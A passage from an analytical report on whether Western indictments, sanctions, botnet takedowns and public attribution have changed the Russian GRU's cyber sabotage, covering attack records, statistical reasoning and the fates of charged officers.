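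Hakmeh and colleagues also conclude that Russia's cyber campaign failed to achieve the strategic effects Moscow seems to have expected. They mainly credit Ukraine's improved defences, the resilience of its institutions and Western help. If they are right, spending money on backups and repair teams may do more against sabotage than spending it on pursuing the saboteurs.

### Escalation

Healey and Snyder, both of Columbia University, doubt that constant contact will settle into a stable competition. A stable system corrects itself when disturbed, but they see no such correction between rival hackers, because each side considers its own operations acceptable and the other's a breach of the rules. According to American intelligence, President Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly in retaliation for the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal, which he believed, perhaps wrongly,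 were American attacks on Russia.

Fischerkeller and Harknett would reply that both sides still have strong reasons to stay below the level of armed attack. Eight years of persistent engagement have not led to war between the United States and Russia. But Healey and Snyder point out that great powers have avoided fighting each other directly for much longer. Restraint in cyberspace may just be a result of this wider peace, and could end if the peace does.

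The two sides are closer on the danger of winning too thoroughly. Fischerkeller and Harknett accept that a state that does so could push the loser towards war, and they conclude that the stronger side should hold back. That advice is hard to reconcile with current American policy. Healey and Snyder quote a senior Pentagon official as saying that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain".

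The danger depends heavily on where the operation takes place. Resetting a router in Pennsylvania damages nothing in Russia, and Moscow would struggle to present it as an attack. But if someone breaks into the GRU's own network, its officers cannot easily tell whether the intruder wants to stop a botnet or prepare for war.

### Other people's machines and the reach of a warrant

The FBI's commands run on routers owned by innocent people who have not given permission. A faulty command could cut off a family's internet connection or a small firm's card payments. The Justice Department says the FBI tested its 2024 and 2026 commands extensively on the affected models, and that neither operation collected the content of users' communications. Owners could reverse the changes, and the FBI worked with internet providers to notify them. These are serious safeguards, though most owners presumably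 learned of the search only afterwards. Leaving the routers alone also carries risks, because the GRU was already using them without permission and had no reason to be careful.

The safeguards depend on a judge's supervision, and American judges have limited jurisdiction. The April 2026 operation covered only the American part of the network. At the campaign's peak in December 2025, Lumen, an internet company whose researchers tracked it, saw more than 18,000 addresses in at least 120 countries contacting the GRU's servers. Lumen blocked traffic to those servers on its own network and worked with foreign partners to take them offline, which helps even where the FBI cannot reset a router. Trend Micro's *Router Roulette* says legal limits and technical difficulties probably prevented the FBI from cleaning every device in 2024. The security company found more than 350 rented data-centre servers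 still compromised after that operation.

### Rebuilding and the measurement of success

The Moobot network recovered quickly after the FBI took down its control server on 26 January 2024. By early February, its criminal operator had moved some of the surviving devices to a new server. Trend Micro found Unit 26165 using a hijacked device to attack government officials around the world on 6 February, 11 days after the takedown.

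Exposure alone may be even easier for the hackers to withstand. Lumen reports that the DNS campaign began small in May 2025 and expanded sharply on 6 August, the day after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a report on another of the unit's password-stealing tools. The hackers probably had the replacement ready, since they can hardly have prepared such an expansion overnight. Lumen expects them to resume by other means after the 2026 takedown too.

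Supporters of persistent engagement can answer that they never promised a lasting victory, since their theory holds that no advantage in cyberspace is permanent and operations therefore have to continue. Hackers who have to rebuild a network have less time for attacks. VPNFilter had about half a million devices and Cyclops Blink only thousands, which might be a sign of lasting damage, but might equally mean that Unit 74455 preferred a smaller network that was harder to notice.

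Healey and Snyder think real success should mean fewer or less severe attacks by states. They see no obvious reduction since 2018 and say the consequences keep getting worse. Cyber Command's leaders tell Congress about dozens of activities but cannot point to an adversary that has backed down. In 2018, Healey had asked for criteria and a timetable for judging success, so that commanders could not keep saying "almost there". Defenders of indictments also face the complaint that they cannot show a decline in attacks.

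The effects of takedowns are easier to measure than those of indictments, because outsiders can measure how long the hackers take to build a comparable network and how many devices it contains. For the GRU, only two such intervals are public, about 13 months after the VPNFilter takedown and less than three weeks after the Moobot takedown. They do not establish a trend, because the two cases involved different GRU units and a criminal rebuilt the network in the second.

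## Did GRU operations change after exposure

The GRU's destructive attacks became rare in early 2018 and stayed rare for almost four years, then became more common than ever after Russia invaded Ukraine. This public record does not neatly fit the critics' prediction that exposure changes nothing. It also does not neatly fit the prediction that GRU units will attack less, or differently, after governments expose them, as they should if indictments, sanctions and public attribution make sabotage much harder or riskier.

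### Attacks and measures since 2015

The table covers cyber operations that erased data or stopped systems working, or tried to. It leaves out espionage, leaks and physical sabotage. An attribution is "strong" if American prosecutors have brought charges or several governments agree, and "fair" if it rests on one government or on security companies. Italics mark two attacks that GRU officers probably did not carry out themselves.

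| Date | Country | Effect | Spread beyond the target | Attribution to the GRU | Western measures that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | France | Sabotage of the broadcaster TV5 Monde | None known | Fair: France, in 2025 | |
| Dec 2015 | Ukraine | Blackout for 230,000 people, 1–6 hours | None known | Strong: US charges; Britain, 95%+ | |
| Dec 2016 | Ukraine | Blackout in a fifth of Kyiv, about an hour | None known | Strong: US charges; Britain, 95%+ | |
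| Dec 2016 | Ukraine | Data loss at the finance ministry and treasury | None known | Strong: US charges | Dec 2016: US sanctions over the election |
| June 2017 | Ukraine | NotPetya | Worldwide, including Russia | Strong: US charges; many governments | |
| Oct 2017 | Ukraine | BadRabbit: disruption at the Kyiv metro and Odesa airport | Russia's central bank and two Russian media outlets | Fair: Britain, 95%+ | |
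| Feb 2018 | South Korea | Data loss during the Winter Olympics opening | The Games' technology contractor | Strong: US charges; Britain, 95%+ | Feb–Oct 2018: NotPetya attribution and US sanctions; first two US indictments; Dutch disclosures |
| Oct 2019 | Georgia | Defacement of about 15,000 websites; two TV stations off air | None known | Strong: US charges; about 20 governments | Feb–Oct 2020: British attribution; EU listings; NotPetya charges |
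| Jan 2022 | Ukraine | WhisperGate on more than 70 government systems | Some in the US and elsewhere, according to officials | Strong: US charges; nine countries | |
| Feb 2022 | Ukraine | Loss of tens of thousands of satellite modems (Viasat) | Parts of Europe | Strong for Russia, weak for the GRU | Mar 2022: Cyclops Blink takedown |
| Apr 2022 | Ukraine | Failed attack on an energy company (Industroyer2) | None | Fair: ESET | Apr 2022: US reward offer |
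| Oct 2022 | Ukraine, Poland | Prestige, fake ransomware, at logistics companies | None known | Fair: Microsoft, ESET | |
| Dec 2023 | Ukraine | Outage at Kyivstar, with 24 million customers | None known | Fair: Ukraine's security service | Jan 2024: Moobot takedown |
| Jan 2024 | Ukraine | Data-erasing program at an energy company | None known | Fair: ESET | Sept–Dec 2024: WhisperGate charges; EU listing of Unit 29155 |
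| *Dec 2024* | *Denmark* | *Attack on a water utility by Z-Pentest* | *None known* | *Weak: proxy group with links to Unit 74455* | Jan–July 2025: EU and British listings |
| 2025 | Almost all in Ukraine | More than ten separate attacks | None known | Fair: ESET | Dec 2025: British listing of eight more officers and the whole GRU |
| *Dec 2025* | *Poland* | *Damage at wind and solar farms* | *None known* | *Weak: governments blame the FSB* | Apr–July 2026: router takedown; EU and British package |

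The Viasat entry is less certain than most reference lists imply, because the UK government's factsheet on the GRU mentions the attack but does not list it under any of the three units. Official sources also give different dates for the Georgian attack. The factsheet dates it to 2018, while the UK government's statement of October 2020 gives 28 October 2019, which matches the American charges.

The GRU may have been active in 2026 even though the table has no entry for that year, because public attribution can take years. France, for example, took ten years to publicly blame the GRU for the attack on TV5 Monde.

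### Four quiet years, then a war

The table lists seven attacks in the 38 months from January 2015 to February 2018, and one in the next 46 months, to the end of 2021. At the earlier rate, there would have been eight or nine in the second period.

The lull in GRU sabotage is the best evidence in the public record in favour of the measures, though their defenders rarely cite it. It began in the same month that the White House and the British government blamed Russia for NotPetya, and American sanctions followed in March. CrowdStrike, an American security company, judged in its report for 2019 that the activities of state hackers named in indictments "show no signs of diminishing", according to Federal Times' *New report questions effectiveness of cyber indictments* (2019). But CrowdStrike was writing about several countries and mostly about espionage, and the GRU's sabotage had nearly stopped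 by then.

The lull could also have happened because Unit 74455 was busy with other work, such as building router networks. Or the unit may have attacked smaller Ukrainian targets without anyone reporting it publicly. Ukraine had been improving its defences since 2014, which should have made attacks fail more often but does not obviously explain why the GRU would stop trying. The state of the war does not obviously explain the lull either, because the front in eastern Ukraine had barely moved since 2015 and the GRU sabotaged Ukraine repeatedly in 2016 and 2017.

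The charges of October 2020 are weaker evidence that exposure changes GRU operations. Unit 74455 had already gone 12 months without a publicly known destructive attack when the charges came, so they cannot have started the pause, which lasted about another 16 months. The unit also kept its Cyclops Blink network running throughout. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indicting Russia’s Most Destructive Cyberwar Unit* predicted that the indictment was unlikely to change how Russia operates in cyberspace.

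On the day of the charges in autumn 2020, the UK government revealed that GRU hackers had been scouting the organisers, sponsors and logistics companies of the Tokyo Olympics, which Japan had postponed to 2021. Their unit had sabotaged the previous Games, and Russia was still in dispute with the Olympic authorities over doping. Yet no government has publicly blamed the GRU for a destructive attack in Tokyo. Exposure may have made the GRU drop a plan, but scouting does not always lead to an attack. The organisers also had nine months' warning to prepare, so exposure may have helped them defend the Games without deterring the GRU.

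The invasion of February 2022 ended the lull. ESET, which has tracked these attacks most closely, lists 19 kinds of destructive software that Sandworm has used since then, some of them several times. Once security software recognises a program, the hackers usually alter it slightly or write a new one. In 2025 ESET investigated more than ten of the group's destructive attacks. The Record reports that the targets between June and September included government bodies and grain, energy and logistics companies.

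Part of this increase comes from better observation. ESET began tracking destructive attacks thoroughly in February 2022 and works closely with Ukraine's response team, so it now sees incidents that might have gone unpublished in 2016. But better observation can hardly account for a rise from one known attack in almost four years to more than ten in one year, and the war is the obvious explanation.

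Events since 2022 provide little evidence about whether the measures work in peacetime. Critics can fairly say that any restraint the measures had produced disappeared once the Kremlin had a strong enough reason to attack, and defenders can fairly reply that nobody expected a travel ban to influence an army at war.

### Attacks that stay inside one network

The GRU has not caused another disaster on NotPetya's scale. The closest since was the Viasat attack, if the GRU carried it out. Hakmeh and colleagues write that it disabled satellite modems in parts of Europe as well as Ukraine, hours before Russian tanks crossed the border. Officials have also mentioned "collateral damage" from WhisperGate in the United States and elsewhere, but have not said what it was. The hackers chose the Polish logistics companies that lost data in October 2022, so those losses were not accidental.

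Sandworm's usual method now limits how far its data-wiping programs spread. According to ESET, the hackers first gain administrator control of an organisation's whole Windows network, then use the Group Policy feature to send the program to every machine. A script ESET found in one recent attack contained the victim's domain name, the name of its central server and the file path to use, so it would work only in that organisation. NotPetya, by contrast, spread by itself to new machines over any connection it found.

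Exposure may not be the only reason the GRU changed. It also had reason to avoid another NotPetya because the malware had struck Russia's largest oil producer. But if its officers learned from this, they did so slowly, since BadRabbit reached Russia's central bank only four months later.

Better defences account for some of the change. NotPetya relied partly on two leaked American tools, and companies have had years to install the patches that block them. An attacker would need new, similarly useful software flaws to repeat the attack. Companies also now know that a supplier's software update can carry an attack, although they still cannot always stop one.

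The war gave the GRU another reason to be precise, because it wanted particular Ukrainian organisations to stop working on particular days. SecurityWeek cites ESET's finding that even the targets outside Ukraine appear linked to the war effort. Russia also had reason to avoid crippling companies across NATO while its army was occupied in Ukraine, because the alliance might have responded with more than sanctions.

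The Western measures could have contributed to the change by giving any GRU officer who had read the NotPetya indictment a practical reason to control an attack's spread. American prosecutors built the main counts on damage to a Pennsylvania hospital group, and an attack that stays inside Ukraine gives them no such victim. There is no public evidence that anyone at the GRU reasoned this way, and the WhisperGate case shows that prosecutors can sometimes bring charges without a comparable victim. The war and the GRU's own interests explain the change well enough without this motive.

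Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger (2026), in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, found that Russian groups active in the EU each hit organisations in an average of 2.75 countries in 2025, compared with 12.2 for the most active groups of all kinds, including state hackers. The Russian figure suggests narrow targeting, but it covers a single year and is not specific to the GRU, so it cannot show that anyone became more careful after 2018.

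### What nine years without a second NotPetya can prove

The absence of another NotPetya is weak evidence that deterrence worked, as a simple calculation shows. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true rate of such attacks.

Suppose that attacks on this scale happen at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. There was one in the five years from 2013 to 2017, which gives a rate of 0.2 a year. Over the nine years from 2018 to 2026, one would then expect 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 attacks. Under these assumptions (statisticians call this a Poisson process), the chance of seeing none at all is

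e^(−1.8) ≈ 0.17

Even if the GRU had not changed its behaviour, there would be about a 17% chance of nine years without another attack like NotPetya.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Assumed rate | Expected attacks, 2018–2026 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| One in 20 years | 0.45 | 64% |
| One in 10 years | 0.9 | 41% |
| One in 5 years | 1.8 | 17% |
| Two in 5 years | 3.6 | 3% |

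The result depends on the choice of 2013 as a starting point, which is arbitrary. Counting from 2008 gives one attack in ten years and raises the chance of a quiet nine years to 41%. Another calculation avoids assuming a rate. If exactly one such attack was going to happen at a random time in the 14 years from 2013 to 2026, the chance of its falling in the first five is 5 in 14, or 36%.

The years without an attack are still some evidence that the rate fell. Someone who thought at the start of 2018 that the rate was equally likely to stay at 0.2 a year or to fall by half should, after nine years with no attack, put the chance of a fall at about 71%. But this is the chance of a fall from any cause, including better patching and the war. If the rate stayed at 0.2, the chance of seeing no attacks would not drop to 5% until the end of 2032, after 15 years.

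Smaller attacks are more informative because there are more of them. By the same method, if attacks had continued at the earlier rate, the chance of seeing at most one from March 2018 to the end of 2021 would have been about 0.2%. That figure overstates the evidence, because GRU attacks come in campaigns and are not independent, and because this period was singled out for looking unusual. Even so, the lull is much harder to attribute to luck than the absence of a second NotPetya.

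### Teams that travel

The UK government's factsheet lists no close-access operation after the one in The Hague in April 2018. This looks like the clearest success of exposure, since the Dutch had hoped to hamper travel for such operations.

The record is too thin to support that conclusion. Nearly everything the public knows about the GRU's travelling teams comes from that one encounter. Without it, there might be almost no known missions from before 2018 either. Outside observers cannot tell whether a team has changed its methods or has just not been caught since.

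Travel also became harder for reasons unrelated to exposure. The pandemic closed borders in 2020. After the 2022 invasion, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officials and closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, so four men with diplomatic passports would have had trouble reaching The Hague even if they had never been publicly identified.

The GRU has found remote substitutes for some work that might once have required people on the spot. Between 2022 and 2024, according to the UK government, Unit 26165 broke into private internet-connected cameras near ports, railway stations, border crossings and military sites in Ukraine, Moldova and 11 NATO countries to track aid on its way to Ukraine. The availability of cheap, poorly secured cameras probably contributed more to this change than any indictment.

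### From false names to hired hands

Before 2018 the GRU mostly hid behind invented identities, such as Guccifer 2.0 and CyberCaliphate. The UK government said GRU officers imitated North Korean and Chinese hackers in South Korea.

Exposure did not end these disguises. WhisperGate and Prestige both posed as ransomware in 2022. In January 2024 Sandworm left a supposed ransom note with a nonexistent bitcoin address at a Ukrainian energy company. But disguise is less useful in a war that Russia wages openly, and by November 2025 the group had dropped it in at least one case. ESET found that the program Sandworm used against a Ukrainian financial institution filled files with the letters ZOV, which are Russian military symbols, and set the same letters as the victim's desktop background.

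The use of proxies has changed more. *Threat Actor Profile*, by the British research institute BISI, describes a clear shift since 2022 towards proxies and "gig economy" recruits for both cyber operations and physical sabotage. Some of these proxies cause physical damage. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from autumn 2026 that pro-Russian hackers had burst pipes, spoiled food and started fires in attacks on Western water facilities, factories and food companies. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026) describes volunteers coordinated by Russia to target utilities in 20 NATO countries. Bendiek and colleagues report that Russian-linked hackers opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam for several hours in April 2025.

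Not all of this activity can be attributed to the GRU. The EU has linked one activist group, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, to Unit 74455, but many others have no proven connection to the service.

The GRU also shares work with more skilled partners. In July 2025 UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned espionage group, broke into a Ukrainian grain logistics company with a malicious email attachment. It apparently passed its access to Sandworm, which erased the company's data in September, according to *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm* (Antoniuk, 2026). ESET could not determine which group had mainly operated one of the tools left on the network. Splitting the job this way makes it harder for a prosecutor to show who did what, whether or not the hackers intended that.

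The timing of the shift to proxies suggests that it had more to do with the war than with exposure. The first charges came in 2018, but the shift became visible only after 2022, when Russia had lost many of its officials in Europe and needed more people than before. Even the UK government, which has reason to credit its own sanctions, connects the use of criminals with Russia's struggle to sustain the war. Defenders of the measures could still argue that the shift shows they made the GRU's work harder, because a service has more reason to hire outsiders if exposure has made its own officers less useful. Hakmeh and colleagues do say that proxies help shield both the state and individuals from sanctions.

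If the measures did help to push sabotage towards amateurs, the result would be mixed. Amateurs seem unlikely to manage another Industroyer, and some of them get caught. But there are many of them, they have less to lose from being named, and they may not know or care how much damage they are about to do. The growth of arson and other physical sabotage also makes the effect of the measures harder to judge, since a fall in the GRU's hacking of Western companies might only mean that someone else now attacks those companies by arson.

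### What researchers have tried to measure

No published study isolates the effect of attribution, charges or sanctions on the GRU's later operations. Researchers have mostly counted the measures themselves.

*Are indictments in absentia an effective deterrent for cyber attacks* (Internet Governance Project, 2019) counts 39 US cyber indictments since 2014, using cases Erin Whittaker compiled from Justice Department announcements and a similar dataset by Garrett Hinck. Of these, 25 were against criminals and 14 were against state-backed hackers. The criminal cases led to 13 extraditions, arrests or convictions, and the state cases led to two. The article concludes that indictments alone do not appear to deter attacks. Its data cannot establish this, because they show that few state-backed hackers reached court but not what the others did after being indicted.

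Work on public attribution has a similar gap. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* examines whether repeated accusations can create an international practice of condemning cyberattacks. It traces official accusations from 2000 to 2023 and looks closely at Iran's 2022 attack on Albania. There are very few sanctions cases to study. When RUSI's taskforce examined the EU's cyber sanctions, the EU had listed only 17 people and four organisations since 2019, and some were Chinese or North Korean, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals*.

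The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research consortium, addressed the question more directly. EuRepoC (2025) announced a paper on the relationship between deterrence measures and the growth of cyber incidents, subtitled *Why deterrence does not work (yet)*. Growth in all incidents does not measure the GRU's conduct, however, because criminals could drive the total up while the GRU attacked less.

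The same problem affects the consortium's latest figures. Bendiek and colleagues, who use its data, found that the share of Russian operations with a disruptive element rose from 55% in 2024 to more than 69% in 2025. European governments sanctioned dozens of Russians in those years, but the rise is weak evidence that the measures failed. The figure includes activists who flood websites with traffic, and the share can rise because espionage has fallen.

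*Rough and Ready* (Healey and Jenkins, 2019) proposes three better ways to measure a policy's effect: counting incidents above a fixed level on the US government's five-step severity scale, counting incidents that resemble a chosen reference case, or following one adversary pursuing one aim. The last suits GRU sabotage best. To separate the effect of a policy from that of better technology, the paper suggests comparing several adversaries, since improved defences should hinder all of them. It also warns that the most dangerous attacks are so rare that one more or one fewer can look like an enormous change. *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Deterrence and Defensibility* (Healey, 2024) still calls for metrics that distinguish deterrence from improved defences.

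Researchers could use EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* to study whether exposure changed GRU operations. The dataset covers 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024, with 60 pieces of information about each. A study could compare GRU units' operations before and after exposure, using Russian units that were still unexposed at the time as a comparison group.

But the measures also affect the data. An indictment reveals old attacks, which are added to the record under their original dates. The 2020 charges, for example, officially attributed several attacks from 2015 to 2019 to the GRU. This raises the count for the years before exposure but not for the years after it, so a unit can appear to have slowed down because investigators have not yet made its latest attacks public.

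## What happened to the people who were named

No government has announced the arrest of any of the 26 GRU officers American prosecutors have charged. Johansson (2026), in *Russian military hacker who targeted Pittsburgh-area nuclear firm evades FBI*, reported in June that the seven men charged in Pittsburgh in October 2018 were all still at large. At least two of the officers charged that year have since held senior posts in the GRU. The people jailed abroad have been criminals, contractors and other helpers, several of whom were caught while travelling.

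### Officers who stayed in the GRU

The Dutch showed the world's press the passport of Evgenii Serebriakov, one of the four men they caught in The Hague in April 2018. According to the EU's sanctions entry for him, which the database OpenSanctions reproduces in French, he has led Sandworm since spring 2022. Exposure probably ended his career as a travelling hacker, but he went on to command the GRU's main sabotage unit, which can do most of its work from Russia. His case is the strongest single piece of evidence against the claim that losing anonymity ruins an officer's career.

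Viktor Netyksho, who commanded Unit 26165 when it hacked the Democratic Party, has also done well. Firmas.lv's *Viktor Borisovich NETYKSHO*, a copy of his British sanctions entry from July 2025, lists him as a major general and refers to his "continuing service in the GRU". He is also involved in training recruits. The Insider's *The GRU's Hogwarts*, an investigation with Le Monde, Der Spiegel and other newspapers, draws on more than 2,000 leaked documents from Bauman University in Moscow, where a department trains students for the GRU. Netyksho signed a letter about its exams in February 2024, and the department's deputy head sent him reports on its staffing.

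The FBI had never managed to find a picture of Netyksho. According to Cybersecurity Help (2023), Ukrainian activists broke into his wife's email account and in 2023 published family photographs and passport details, which forced him to postpone a holiday with his son.

Yuriy Denisov, the colonel charged in 2024 over the WhisperGate attacks, does not seem to have become much more careful. The Insider's *Hidden Bear* found 687 comments he left on Telegram, the last of them in April 2025, seven months after prosecutors unsealed the charges. He used one phone number for all his online accounts. This does not fit well with the claim that GRU groups "pause and retool" after an indictment, although an officer's private habits may not reflect how his unit runs its servers.

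These three careers are a poor sample of the 26, because journalists and sanctions officials notice people who are promoted or careless, while an officer whom the GRU quietly moved to a dull job would leave little trace. The cases show that exposure doesn't always end a career, but it may still often harm one.

The charges may also have named the wrong person. Amin Stigal is the only civilian defendant in the WhisperGate case. The Insider found that his father, Timur, had built up Unit 29155's hacking team, but found no digital trace connecting Amin to its hackers. It suggests that investigators may have mistaken the father's traces for the son's, or that Amin helped without knowing it. Amin calls the charges "complete nonsense and lies". He would have to surrender to an American court to clear his name, so the question may never be settled.

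### Yermakov and Klyushin

More is publicly known about Ivan Yermakov than about any other charged officer, because prosecutors later caught his business partner, Vladislav Klyushin. They charged Yermakov twice in 2018 for his work in Unit 26165, and again in 2021 for helping to steal companies' unpublished financial news and trade shares using it. By then he had left the GRU, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Extradited for Role in Hacking and Illegal Trading Scheme*. He worked for M-13, a Moscow technology company where Klyushin was first deputy director.

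The Record reports that the scheme made about $90 million, of which Klyushin gained an estimated $38 million. The traders bought shares in companies such as Tesla and Snap and earned about 900% on the suspect investments, while the market rose about 25%.

Swiss police arrested Klyushin in March 2021 while he was on a skiing trip. Switzerland extradited him to the United States, where a Boston jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. He had served a little over three years, counting from his arrest, when the United States sent him home in the 2024 prisoner exchange.

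Klyushin's trial came closer than any other to testing the evidence against a charged GRU officer. *How the Government Proved Their Case against John Podesta's Hacker* (2023), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, uses the trial to answer commentators who had dismissed the 2018 election charges because no court would ever test them. That answer is only partly right, because the jury had to weigh evidence of Yermakov's hacking but was deciding whether Klyushin was guilty of fraud, not who had stolen the Democratic Party's emails.

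The best evidence for defenders of the measures is what investigators learned about Yermakov, a rich man who cannot safely go abroad. The former prosecutor Stephen Frank, who led the case, told Johansson that Yermakov "very much wanted to leave Russia" and had discussed travelling under a false name with a fake passport. Yermakov has therefore lost something he values. Frank has reason to think the case worthwhile, but he is describing what the investigation found, whereas most claims about how charges affect hackers are guesses.

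Critics can point out that Yermakov is still free after three sets of charges, and that Russia got Klyushin back with most of his sentence unserved. There is also no sign that the 2018 charges pushed Yermakov out of espionage and into fraud. emptywheel's *That's How You End Up as a Defendant in a Court Room* (2023) dates one of the mistakes that helped convict Klyushin to 9 May 2018, two months before prosecutors first named Yermakov.

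Secrecy probably helped to catch Klyushin. The FBI's Pittsburgh office assumes that Yermakov knows about his warrants and avoids countries that might hand him over. Klyushin had no such warning, because the court kept the charges against him secret until he reached the United States. A government that most wants an arrest should keep the charges secret and wait for the suspect to travel to a country that might hand him over.

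### Obrezko and others who travelled

Denis Obrezko made much the same mistake as Klyushin when he flew to Phuket, Thailand, on 31 October 2025. A week later, Thai police working with the FBI raided his hotel room and seized his laptop, phone and cryptocurrency wallet. Thailand extradited him, and he first appeared in court in Boston in June 2026.

Prosecutors accuse him of supporting Void Blizzard, a Russian espionage group that steals emails in bulk from governments and companies in NATO countries. He faces a single charge of conspiring to gain unauthorised access to a protected computer, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The FBI links him to cryptocurrency payments for a rented server and a web domain that the hackers used, and says the victims include at least 11 American companies. He has pleaded not guilty and could be sentenced to up to ten years in prison if convicted.

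According to the FBI's affidavit, Obrezko was in the FSB from 2012 to 2017. When the attacks took place, he was deputy director of Yutek, a private company that the FBI says spied "at the behest of the Russian government". He is not charged as a GRU officer, and nothing published about the case ties him to the GRU, so his case does not show that GRU officers are any easier to arrest.

RFE/RL's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* explains how investigators found Obrezko. They traced the payments to an email address, linked it to a Google account in his real name, and matched that to social media and PayPal accounts with his phone number and date of birth. On 27 May 2025, Microsoft and the Dutch government exposed the group without naming its members. Within hours, according to the affidavit, Obrezko emailed an associate to arrange a meeting that day. He evidently took the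 news seriously, but he still went on holiday five months later.

Thailand extradited him despite Russia's efforts to get him back. Antoniuk reports in *Hacker linked to Void Blizzard faces charges over cyberespionage campaign* that Russian diplomats visited him in detention and asked for his return, and that Russia put him on an international wanted list.

RFE/RL notes that such arrests have been less common since 2021. They may be increasing again. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026) reports extraditions from Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand within about three months. The table includes some of these cases and two from the EU.

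| Person | Accusation | Arrest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yevgeny Nikulin | Hacking LinkedIn | Czech Republic, October 2016 | Seven-year sentence in the US; deported to Russia in 2023 |
| Vladislav Klyushin | Trading on hacked company news | Switzerland, March 2021 | Nine-year sentence; exchanged in 2024 |
| Searzhudin Aktulayev | Sending malicious files to about 80,000 users of a site for freelancers | Cyprus, May 2025 | Extradited to the US in August 2026 |
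| Denis Obrezko | Supporting Void Blizzard | Thailand, November 2025 | Pleaded not guilty in Boston in 2026 |
| Two men who ran hosting companies | Breaking EU sanctions | Netherlands, May 2026 | Charged |
| An unnamed activist | Membership of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn | Spain, reported July 2026 | Not known |

The Spanish arrest is the one most closely connected to the GRU's saboteurs, because the EU links Cyber Army of Russia Reborn to Unit 74455. The FBI supported the operation, according to SC Media's *Suspected pro-Russia hacktivist arrested in Spain with FBI support* (2026).

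The Dutch arrests show that a sanctions listing can lead to the arrest of Russian intelligence's suppliers in their own country, even if it hardly affects officers in Moscow. In 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark Industries Solutions, an internet provider that Russian intelligence agencies often used for attacks. The two arrested men's companies then took over its technical infrastructure, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports, and Dutch financial investigators accuse the men of making economic resources available in breach of sanctions law.

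### Impuls and the recruits

Impuls, the company that Britain accuses of helping Unit 29155 recruit students, looks at first like another supplier of this kind. The Next Web's *The EU has stopped sanctioning Russian hackers and started sanctioning the machine* calls it the most novel target of the July 2026 sanctions.

Impuls's owner, Evgeniy Bashev, belongs to the GRU's Unit 29155, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/796 concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2026). The company is therefore unlikely to drop the GRU to save its other business, as an independent recruitment agency might. The Council says Impuls provided cover, servers and payments while appearing to have no connection with the state. It also says that Roman Puntus, who supervised the unit's hackers, set up a second front company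 with a similar name, Aegeon-Impulse. Neither Britain nor the EU listed Aegeon-Impulse in July, and the unit could register a third company without much difficulty.

The Insider, which used leaked messages and the logs of an abandoned GRU server, gives a fuller account of the recruitment that does not involve Impuls. In 2019 the unit decided to hire its own hackers because freelancers were expensive and criminal gangs were troublesome. Puntus and Timur Stigal went to Voronezh, where 100 young programmers from eight local universities were competing in a hacking contest. Their first recruit was Vitaly Shevchenko, a 22-year-old student at the city's air force academy. His starting salary was 400,000 roubles a month, just over $5,100.

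Shevchenko and the other students were the people a warning might have deterred, because they could still choose not to join. They began joining in early 2020, after the United States had charged GRU officers in two cases and sanctioned more than a dozen. Their decision to join is only weak evidence that warnings fail, because those officers belonged to other units, nobody outside Russia had yet identified Unit 29155's hackers, and there is no record of the students who refused.

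Unit 74455 (Sandworm) could still hire from Bauman, one of Russia's best technical universities, years after the NotPetya charges. The Insider reports that Bauman's GRU department was training 429 future contract officers in 2024, and that one of that year's graduates, Alexei Kondrashov, went straight to the unit. It is not clear whether the unit now has to pay more or accept weaker candidates, as defenders of such charges would expect.

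Naming Impuls could help students who would otherwise think they were joining an ordinary technology firm. But the announcement came years late for that purpose, and it would have to reach them in Russian before they signed a contract. The Insider quotes an analyst at a European research centre on hybrid threats who thinks sanctions could extend to the universities, companies and teachers involved. Bauman has more than 30,000 students, most of whom presumably have nothing to do with the GRU. Sanctioning the whole university could even help the recruiters, because students whom foreign employers already avoid give up less by accepting the GRU's offer.

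### Travel, money and freedom to leave

GRU hackers rarely need to go abroad for work. Unit 29155's hackers do most of theirs from their desks, according to The Cipher Brief's *A Russian Intel Unit's Journey from Hit Squad to Geek Squad*, so a travel ban mainly keeps them from taking holidays and visiting family abroad. When they do travel, the state can give them false papers. Denisov has been to Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands under one false name and to Turkey and Azerbaijan under another. Contractors and criminals usually have to arrange their own travel. They may also be more willing to go abroad, because they haven't been told that a court has issued a warrant.

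Being confined to Russia is a greater hardship for people with more money. Klyushin had millions to spend and went skiing in Switzerland. An officer on a state salary, even a generous one, can spend it in Russia, as Puntus did on luxury hotels in Sochi. Officers also have few assets abroad for a foreign government to freeze.

Among the people named, criminals are the least safe from prosecution in Russia. In late 2024 Russian authorities charged a ransomware suspect whom state media identified as Mikhail Matveev. He said he had paid two fines and lost his cryptocurrency (KrebsOnSecurity, 2024). There is no public sign that Russia has prosecuted any of the GRU officers indicted in the United States for the attacks described in their indictments.

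Officers have less freedom to leave than contractors or criminals, but some do. The Insider reports that Shevchenko quit in late 2021 after a quarrel with Puntus. The EU sanctioned him more than three years later, and Britain followed in July 2025. Britain also sanctioned Yermakov in 2025 for hacking Yulia Skripal's email in 2013, although American prosecutors had described him as a former officer in 2021. Both men may deserve sanctions for what they did in the service, but a young hacker thinking of leaving the GRU would learn from their cases that he could still be sanctioned after resigning. If governments want such people to leave, they could say publicly that they will consider lifting sanctions on those who do.

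## Which legal powers would cover sabotage of an AI developer

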